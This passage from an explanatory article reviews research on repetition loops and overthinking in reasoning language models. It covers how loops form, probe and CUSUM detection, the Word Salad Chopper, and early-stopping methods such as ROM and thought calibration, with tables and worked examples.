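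The rates also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of the problems at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 (the setting in the table) and 19% at 1.0. Phi-4-reasoning's rate of number loops, however, rose from 20% at the lowest temperature to 39% at the highest.

Some of the loops are partly the fault of the questions. At least five of the puzzles that Duan and colleagues print as examples have no solution, or more than one:

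- A path puzzle blocks every grid point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by 1, so no path from 0 to the goal at 36 can get past 3.
- A Tower of Hanoi puzzle allows two of the disks only one move each. In any solution, every disk except the largest has to move at least twice.
- A puzzle about twelve liars and truth-tellers has two valid answers. Qwen3-32B found both, decided that it must have made a mistake because such puzzles usually have one answer, and repeated this until it was cut off.

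LoopBench therefore partly measures how models respond to impossible or ambiguous questions, and its rates may not carry over to problems that are hard but solvable. Its count of number loops can also include correct answers. In one example, the model must give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for a model that uses one token per digit.

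### How a loop starts and why it continues

According to Duan and colleagues, a statement loop begins when the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. It then uses words such as "But" and "Wait" more often and returns to the same ideas in different words. To detect these loops, the researchers sorted the hidden states of a trace's sentences into 200 groups. In the traces they show, the model began cycling through the same few groups well before it repeated a sentence word for word.

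The repetition then sustains itself through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when choosing the next one. The models in the study gave most of their attention to the very start of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, they make another repetition more likely, and the model's uncertainty about the next token falls almost to zero. Number loops can reach this stage without an impasse, because a recurring decimal already fills the recent text with a repeating pattern.

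Most of this evidence is correlational. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal support. Adjusting the attention of five models during generation cut their average loop rate from 37.0% to 27.2% on prompts designed to cause loops.

Some models get stuck where others carry on, a difference that attention doesn't explain. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute it to imperfect training in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They studied OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the traces of a larger one, QwQ-32B. When tokens were chosen without randomness, the small model looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems and QwQ-32B in 4%. The researchers also cut off one of the small model's traces just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B made progress and did not loop, so the text alone had not made the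 loop inevitable.

Their explanation is that a useful next step is often hard to learn, while restating a known fact is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, training splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating a fact still has 30%, so a student that always picks the most likely option will restate the fact every time.

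A loop can also contain real but futile work. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again.

### Recognising a loop under way

Duan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the hidden states of looping text from those of normal reasoning. Even a linear probe had an AUC of about 0.99 or higher for every model and both kinds of loop. This is unsurprising, because the hidden states become nearly identical from one repetition to the next.

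Recognition is nearly solved for exact repetition, but it is harder when the definition of a loop includes ideas that recur in new words. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), GPT-5.4 read traces from Qwen3.5-Plus and labelled those that kept returning to the same ideas without making progress. Probes on three smaller Qwen3.5 models matched those labels 87% to 91.5% of the time, on a test set where about half the traces looped.

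A high AUC also does not show when the alarm comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule based only on length had an almost perfect AUC on its data, because every loop ran to the token limit. That rule fires only at the limit, too late to save any computation.

### Predicting a loop

To raise an alarm before any text repeats, Duan and colleagues watch for a lasting rise in the probe's score. They use CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a standard method for noticing that a series of measurements has shifted. The probe gives sentence *i* a score *x*ᵢ, and the software updates a running total:

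*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. Scores above *r* raise the total and scores below *r* lower it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when *S* stays above a threshold *h* for *p* sentences in a row, so a single odd sentence can't trigger it.

For example, take *r* = 0.2, *h* = 1.5 and *p* = 2:

| Sentence | Score *x* | Total *S* | Sentences in a row above 1.5 |
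|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2: alarm |

The researchers tested the detector on statement loops only, with eight open models. With *p* between 3 and 5, it caught 64% to 76% of the loops before the repetition began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens). It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. With *p* at 1, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%. The test sets had as few as 50 looping and 50 normal traces per model, so each rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 points.

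The false alarm rates are higher than I would expect from the paper's description of the threshold. Duan and colleagues set aside 50 normal traces per model for calibration and describe *h* as 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total on normal traces. If the test traces were similar to those 50, a new one should exceed even the highest total only about 2% of the time. Either the calibration traces were unusual or the researchers set the threshold in some other way.

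Half the test traces looped, far more than in ordinary use. On traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detector had a 76% detection rate and a 28% false positive rate. If only 5% of traces looped, then out of 1,000 traces it would catch 38 of the 50 looping ones early, but it would also flag 266 of the 950 normal ones. Only 38 of its 304 alarms, or one in eight, would be correct.

Some of the 38 early warnings may be luck. A detector that raises an alarm on 28% of normal traces will probably also raise some by chance on traces that later loop. De Negri and colleagues allow for this by comparing each detector with alarms placed at random. They also criticise Duan and colleagues for tuning the threshold to detect loops when the aim was to predict them.

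Their own test ran three open models, not specialised for long reasoning, on ordinary prompts, and only a few percent of responses looped. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation responses raised an alarm. On Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first alarm came before the loop in most of the looping responses that the probes flagged, typically by 137 to 232 tokens. On Mistral-7B, it usually came after the loop had started. Probes can therefore predict loops with far fewer false alarms than Duan and colleagues had, but with much less warning and not on every model.

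### Stopping a loop after it starts

A program can also stop the model once it starts repeating itself. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any string of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. vLLM, a program for running open models, has a similar rule built in. According to vLLM's *sampling params* page, the rule is off by default, and the operator sets the maximum pattern length and the required number of repeats. These rules need no training or access to hidden states, so they also work on closed models that show their traces.

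Such a rule wastes more computation when the cycle is longer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, twenty repetitions of a 30-token sentence use only 600, while twenty repetitions of a 1,000-token argument use 20,000. None of the text-based rules that De Negri and colleagues tested warned of loops in advance much more often than random alarms did.

Exact rules can miss loops in which the wording changes slightly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) allows for small changes by ignoring capitalization, spacing and list markers when checking for four identical lines in a row. This check would still miss a model that keeps rephrasing the same doubt.

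In *Word Salad Chopper*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use a probe to catch inexact repetition. To make training labels, they split 1,000 traces per model into paragraphs and used a separate model to measure how similar the paragraphs were in meaning. A paragraph counted as repetition if its similarity to one of the previous 100 was at least 0.99 out of 1. They labelled everything from the first run of such paragraphs onward as repetition. Comparing every pair of paragraphs would be too slow while a model is writing, so they trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the hidden state at each paragraph break. By their estimate, this adds at most 0.4% to the running time.

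When the probe flags two paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short, the software cuts the trace there. It then adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model write a few thousand more tokens.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe labelled 88% to 94% of paragraphs correctly in seven of eight tests. The exception was AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, with 78%. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy was between 78% and 88%. These are the effects on the length and accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers:

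| Test | Temperature | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 12,974 → 6,027 | 45.0% → 42.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.6 | 6,201 → 5,345 | 43.4% → 43.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 4,925 → 3,399 | 87.6% → 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3,597 → 3,215 | 90.8% → 90.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 15,305 → 12,239 | 37.9% → 36.3% |

The large savings are at temperature 0, which few people should use with these models. Pipis and colleagues note that most developers recommend a higher temperature to avoid loops. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the temperature to 0.6 shortened the answers almost as much as the Word Salad Chopper did at 0. At 0.6, the Chopper saved 3% to 20% of this model's tokens, which is still worthwhile for a method that adds so little compute.

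Cutting is also riskier at temperature 0.6. Xie and colleagues say that a model rarely escapes once repetition starts, and at temperature 0 at least 82% of the paragraphs after that point were repetition. At 0.6, the figure for the 7B model on AIME 2025 was only 14%, so most of what followed was not near-exact repetition and some may have been useful. The training labels still mark every paragraph after repetition starts as repetition, which may help explain the probe's poor accuracy there.

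The probe detects repetition only once it is under way. In one trace, the model's reasoning kept returning to the question of why adding 6,270 and 3,737 step by step gave 9,997 instead of 10,007. The probe's score was almost exactly 0 when the model first wrote the question, still below 0.0001 when it wrote nearly the same sentence 46 paragraphs later, and 1.0 after many more repetitions. In another trace, the software stopped a model that was trying one value of *k* after another without reaching a conclusion. Stopping it was probably right, but a proof that requires checking thirty cases would look similar for a while.

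Many programs also offer repetition penalties, which make tokens less likely once the model has used them. These penalties can do more harm than the loops. A frequency penalty, one common type, lowered the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%, probably because mathematics has to reuse the same symbols. Frequency penalties can also act slowly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports a loop in Qwen3-8B that reached its 86th repetition before one broke it.

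Predicting a loop seems to have little advantage over stopping it promptly once it starts. Duan and colleagues compared the two by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer", either after a sentence pattern had repeated three times or at the earlier CUSUM alarm. Given up to 4,000 more tokens, the models finished their reasoning, whether or not the answer was right, in 58% to 82% of cases after the repetition and 66% to 88% after the alarm. The average gain was five percentage points, or two or three traces out of 50 per model. Acting on the alarm would also save about 1,500 tokens per loop caught, but it would interrupt about a quarter to a third of normal traces.

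Some developers now train models not to loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage that uses each model's own loops as examples of what to avoid. If this makes loops rarer, early warnings will become less reliable. With 1% of traces looping instead of 5%, the detector that was right in one of every eight alarms would be right in fewer than 3%.

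## ROM: reasoning that goes on after the answer has been found

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has found the answer, and it can do this without repeating itself. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to identify overthinking while the model is writing. The detector shortened answers by 45% on average, with little or no loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether it stopped each trace at the right point, because researchers define that point in several ways.

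### Why length is a poor measure

Hard problems need long traces, and a late check sometimes corrects an error. *DyCon* (2026) found that even the step at which the right answer first appears varies widely between traces.

Longer traces tend to be less accurate, but this is weaker evidence of overthinking than it seems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) points out that models finish easy problems early, so the traces still running are increasingly the hard ones. Suppose a model is working on four problems and would get three right if stopped now. When it finishes two of those three, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

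On MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the traces that kept going rose by 8.5 points, but easier problems left the group as their traces finished, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. Further reasoning also improved the answers of the five other models tested.

Overthinking sometimes loses a right answer, but usually it only wastes computation. Zhou and colleagues took 379 traces in which the small model already had the right answer, and had it continue each one four times from that point. It lost the answer in 3.6% of the continuations, mostly on a few problems.

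### Where overthinking begins

Here is another invented trace for the chair invoice, this time with a mistake that the model corrects:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,152 − 960 = 192, so the extra is 192 euros. |
| 2 | 192 is 25% of 960 and sales tax is 20%, so the answer is a delivery charge. |
| 3 | Wait, 0.2 × 960 = 192. The answer is sales tax. |
| 4 | Check: 1.2 × 960 = 1,152. Yes, sales tax. |
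| 5 | Alternatively, if the extra were 25%, the total would be 960 + 240 = 1,200. That can't be right. |
| 6 | So the supplier added sales tax. |

ROM places the boundary at the end of the first correct solution, which is step 3, and labels steps 4 to 6 as overthinking. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for nearly the same point but does not assume that everything after it is redundant.

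*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a measure that needs no answer key. The model gives a trial answer after each step, and the measure finds the first one that matches the model's final answer. Across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that point. In the invented trace, that point is step 3 at the latest, or step 1 if the model would already have answered "sales tax" then. A model that settled early on a wrong answer would also have such a point, so the measure can't distinguish wasted checking from a failure to find the mistake.

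The "reasoning completion point" is the point beyond which more thinking brings no gain. Wei, Pang and colleagues presented it at the language-processing conference ACL in *The Evolution of Thought* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025), describes what happens when researchers cut off a model's thinking at different lengths. If they cut it off very early, the model gives a short and often wrong answer. If they cut it off somewhat later, the model makes up for the missing reasoning by writing a longer answer. At the completion point, accuracy levels off and the answers become short.

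Suppose the model repeats the check from step 4 in its answer if it is stopped after step 3, but just states the result if it is stopped after step 4. The completion point is then the end of step 4. To mark real traces, however, Wei and colleagues looked for the model's first definitive answer. Taken literally, that rule would put the completion point at step 2, where the answer is wrong.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, count possible signs of overthinking instead of marking a point:

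- **Restarts** are phrases such as "dead end", "let me try another" and "alternatively". Step 5 has one.
- **Contradictions** are phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right". Step 5 has one.
- **Hedges** are words such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure". Step 3 has one.
- **Recomputed numbers** appear at least three times near arithmetic signs. The figure 960 qualifies, although it is only the price of the chairs.
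- **Repetition** is the largest overlap in five-token sequences between separate 200-token stretches. The invented trace is too short to measure, and this method would miss most rephrasing anyway.

A sixth measure flags traces that are unusually long compared with other attempts at the same problem.

The hedge in the invented trace is in step 3, the most useful step. Hedges and similar signs are hard to interpret in real traces too. Wrong traces had about four times as many restarts as right ones, but they were also longer. Among the shortest fifth of 960 traces from a small Nvidia model, wrong and right traces differed most clearly in recomputed numbers, with 14.6 per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 in right ones. Lee and colleagues then trained the model to stop abandoning right answers. Compared with a similar training method, this raised contradictions from 0.85 to 0.96 per trace and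 average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.4%. More contradictions may therefore mean that a model is catching more of its mistakes.

### How ROM decides where to cut

Wang and colleagues made training data by having the reasoning model QwQ answer 400 MATH-500 problems. GPT-4o split each response into attempts, each ending in an explicit answer, and helped compare those answers with the answer key. Tokens up to the end of the first correct attempt were labeled "efficient", and later tokens "overthinking". The researchers left out responses with only one attempt or no correct one, which left 284. They then marked the boundary by hand in 100 of these without seeing the labels. Their boundary matched the labeled one in 90 cases and was one attempt away in nine more.

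In 273 of the 284 responses, the first attempt was correct. A detector trained on these could learn that any second attempt is overthinking, and then stop models that were about to correct a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite correct first attempts so that they ended in a wrong answer. They followed each with a correct attempt and labelled the whole sequence "efficient". Any further correct attempts counted as overthinking. By this rule, the mistaken step 2 of the invented trace is efficient, because it comes before the first correct solution.

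The detector gives every token a score in three stages:

1. It reads the model's hidden state at one late layer and combines it with the hidden states of the prompt and earlier tokens.
2. It updates a memory of 1,024 numbers. Apart from a small correction, each number becomes (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × new value, where the detector calculates *z* and the new value from the current token and the old memory. If the old value is 0.2, the new one is 0.9 and *z* is 0.1, the result is 0.27.
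3. It converts the memory into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token is overthinking.

The memory lets evidence build up over many tokens. When the researchers replaced it with a linear classifier, accuracy on the training tokens fell from 96.1% to 62.5%.

When a score first exceeds 0.5, the software goes back to the nearest line break or sentence end. If the sentence before that point is unfinished or begins with a word such as "Wait", the software goes back one more sentence. It deletes everything after that point, 25 to 45 tokens on average, then adds a prompt for the final answer and lets the model write a short conclusion. If the score crossed 0.5 in the middle of step 4, the cut would probably fall at the end of step 3.

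A detector like this might respond whenever the model has just stated an answer, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simple probe on Qwen3-8B. The probe's average score was 0.80 just after correct solutions and 0.36 just after wrong ones. A second probe, trained to distinguish correct endings from wrong ones, had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier given only the words. Only 29 of the 725 endings in that test were wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the hidden states seem to contain some information about correctness.

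### Tokens saved and answers lost

Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each on held-out MATH-500 problems and four other benchmarks, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. These are the results for two of the models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B tokens | Gemma-4-12B accuracy | Gemma-4-12B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
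| MATH-500 | 90.3% → 90.7% | −47% | 78.3% → 85.0% | −60% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.9% → 99.8% | −68% | 92.5% → 98.0% | −77% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.0% → 27.3% | −34% | 32.3% → 33.0% | −43% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.9% → 44.6% | −33% | 31.3% → 36.4% | −42% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 76.7% → 79.0% | −64% | 64.3% → 73.8% | −57% |

Across all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, answers became 28% to 77% shorter. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 22 combinations and fell by less than one point in the other three.

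The reduction in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy. The MMLU-Pro results in the table come from only 70 questions. On 980 others, Qwen3-8B still used 62% fewer tokens, but its accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Zhou and colleagues also calculated that even using the answer key to choose the best stopping point would raise MATH-500 accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.5 points on two distilled DeepSeek models. ROM changed MATH-500 accuracy by less than half a point on four of its five models, which fits that estimate, but Gemma gained 6.7 points.

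The token limit may also have affected the comparison. Gemma averaged 7,636 tokens on AIME 2025 without ROM, so the limit probably cut off many of its traces, and the model might have scored higher with a higher limit. But forcing an answer from such traces does not explain ROM's gains, because adding the same final prompt to the full traces changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.4 points.

Accuracy depends on where the reasoning is cut. ROM scored 90.7% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, but cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length scored 84.0%, even though the overall share of reasoning kept was the same.

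ROM stops some traces too soon. In 15 Qwen3-8B traces, the model first gave a wrong answer and later corrected it. A version of ROM trained without the rewritten attempts cut 10 of these traces before the first correct solution was complete, and the full version cut 2. In 130 traces without such a correction, both versions cut 10% to 11% too early.

An early cut doesn't always lose the answer, because the model may still reach it in the conclusion. On the 70 MMLU-Pro questions, which Qwen3-8B answered three times each, 161 of the 210 answers were right without ROM. With ROM, 5 of those became wrong and 10 of the 49 wrong ones became right. In a separate example, the question was how to challenge a state's ban on nuclear waste disposal. The model repeatedly gave the right answer, the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, but in a longer trace it eventually rejected that answer. ROM stopped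 the reasoning at token 2,878, while the answer was still right.

### Stopping without training or with a guarantee

ROM needs a labelled training set and a new detector for each model. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, avoid both by watching how uncertain the model is about its next token. They measure this uncertainty with entropy, and words such as "wait" and "but" often appear where it is high. The software calculates:

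deviation = average entropy of the last 512 tokens / average entropy of the whole trace so far

It stops the model when the ratio exceeds 2. For example, if the recent average is 0.6 and the overall average is 0.25, the ratio is 2.4 and the model has to answer. Comparing with the trace's own average adjusts for models and problems that produce more uncertainty throughout. But if uncertainty is high from the start, the overall average is also high, and the ratio may never exceed 2. The method should also miss exact loops, in which uncertainty falls almost to zero.

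Guan and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics and science. Average accuracy rose by about four points, but the models used only 1% to 8% fewer tokens. Accuracy sometimes fell, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which dropped from 32.3% to 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The ROM researchers found almost no effect when they tried the method on Qwen3-8B, where it stopped only 3.7% of MATH-500 answers. However, they had no official code, and their version checked the ratio after every token, which Guan and colleagues had found works less well than checking only at natural breaks in the text.

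*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee. Its most reliable probe estimates whether the model would give the same answer now as after its full reasoning. The software stops the reasoning when the estimate is high enough. A lower threshold saves more tokens but changes more answers.

The threshold is chosen with Learn-then-Test, which *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes as a general method for keeping a chosen risk below a target with a stated confidence. The software tries thresholds on a calibration set of 450 problems, starting with the most cautious, and keeps the last one that passes a statistical test. If the user accepts changes to 10% of answers and wants 95% confidence, a threshold that changed 30 of the 450 answers would pass, because a true rate of 10% would produce 30 or fewer changes only about 1% of the time. A threshold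 that changed 38 would fail, because the same rate would produce 38 or fewer changes about 15% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

| | ROM | Path deviation | Thought calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labelled traces and a detector for each model | Token probabilities | Labelled traces, a probe for each model and a calibration set |
| Tokens saved | 28% to 77% | 1% to 8% | Up to 60% on similar problems, up to 20% on other benchmarks |
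| Effect on accuracy | Same or higher in 22 of 25 tests | About +4 points on average | Little change at these savings |
| Guarantee | None | None | Limits the average risk on similar problems |

The studies used different models, problems and token limits, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

The guarantee holds on average over many problems, not for each trace, and only if new problems resemble the calibration set. It limits how often stopping early changes the model's answer, but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues also tried a probe that predicts whether the answer is correct, but it was overconfident, partly because the model could not solve some of the problems.

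### Questions without an answer key

ROM's labels require a known answer, so mathematics is the natural subject to train it on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their training method has the same limit. Wang and colleagues also tested ROM on 64 MMLU-Pro questions with the answer options removed, and it shortened the responses by 35% with no loss of accuracy. But GPT-4o still graded those responses against known answers.

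Many questions have no "first correct solution". If someone asks whether to move a business to another city, another hour of thought after the first reasonable recommendation might reveal a serious drawback, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as reasoning that continues after the gain from each further thought drops below a chosen threshold. That definition could cover open questions, but someone would still have to measure the gain and choose the threshold. Checking whether the answer has stopped changing doesn't require an answer key, but a bad recommendation may also be stable.

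Another gap is problems that a model can't solve. Every response in ROM's training data contains at least one correct attempt, and ROM usually stopped less often on problems the model never solved. A model can therefore keep reasoning about a problem it can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a second stopping rule, which ends the reasoning when the model seems unlikely to find the answer within its limit.

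Even in mathematics, saving tokens at equal accuracy shows that stopping was useful, but it doesn't show that the detector found the right point in each trace. Overall accuracy can stay the same because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On easy questions, the model may be able to answer correctly almost from the start, so even a badly placed cut does no harm.

Deciding whether to stop requires comparing the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the final answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first trace and 25% likely in the second, stopping raises the chance of a correct answer in the first and lowers it in the second. A detector that predicts only whether the final answer will be right can't distinguish the two traces.

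Zhou and colleagues also inserted a false correction, with a wrong answer, into 90 traces where the model had already found the right answer. The model was right 32% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but it recovered and was right 94% of the time when they let it continue. Under ROM's labelling rule, that recovery would count as overthinking because it comes after the first correct solution.

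The rule also counts every later check as overthinking, even though the model can't be certain its answer is right when it starts the check. Wang and colleagues tried a more cautious rule that treats the first attempt after the correct solution, usually a check, as productive. With this rule, Qwen3-8B's answers were 37% longer than with the original, and average accuracy was 0.25 points higher.
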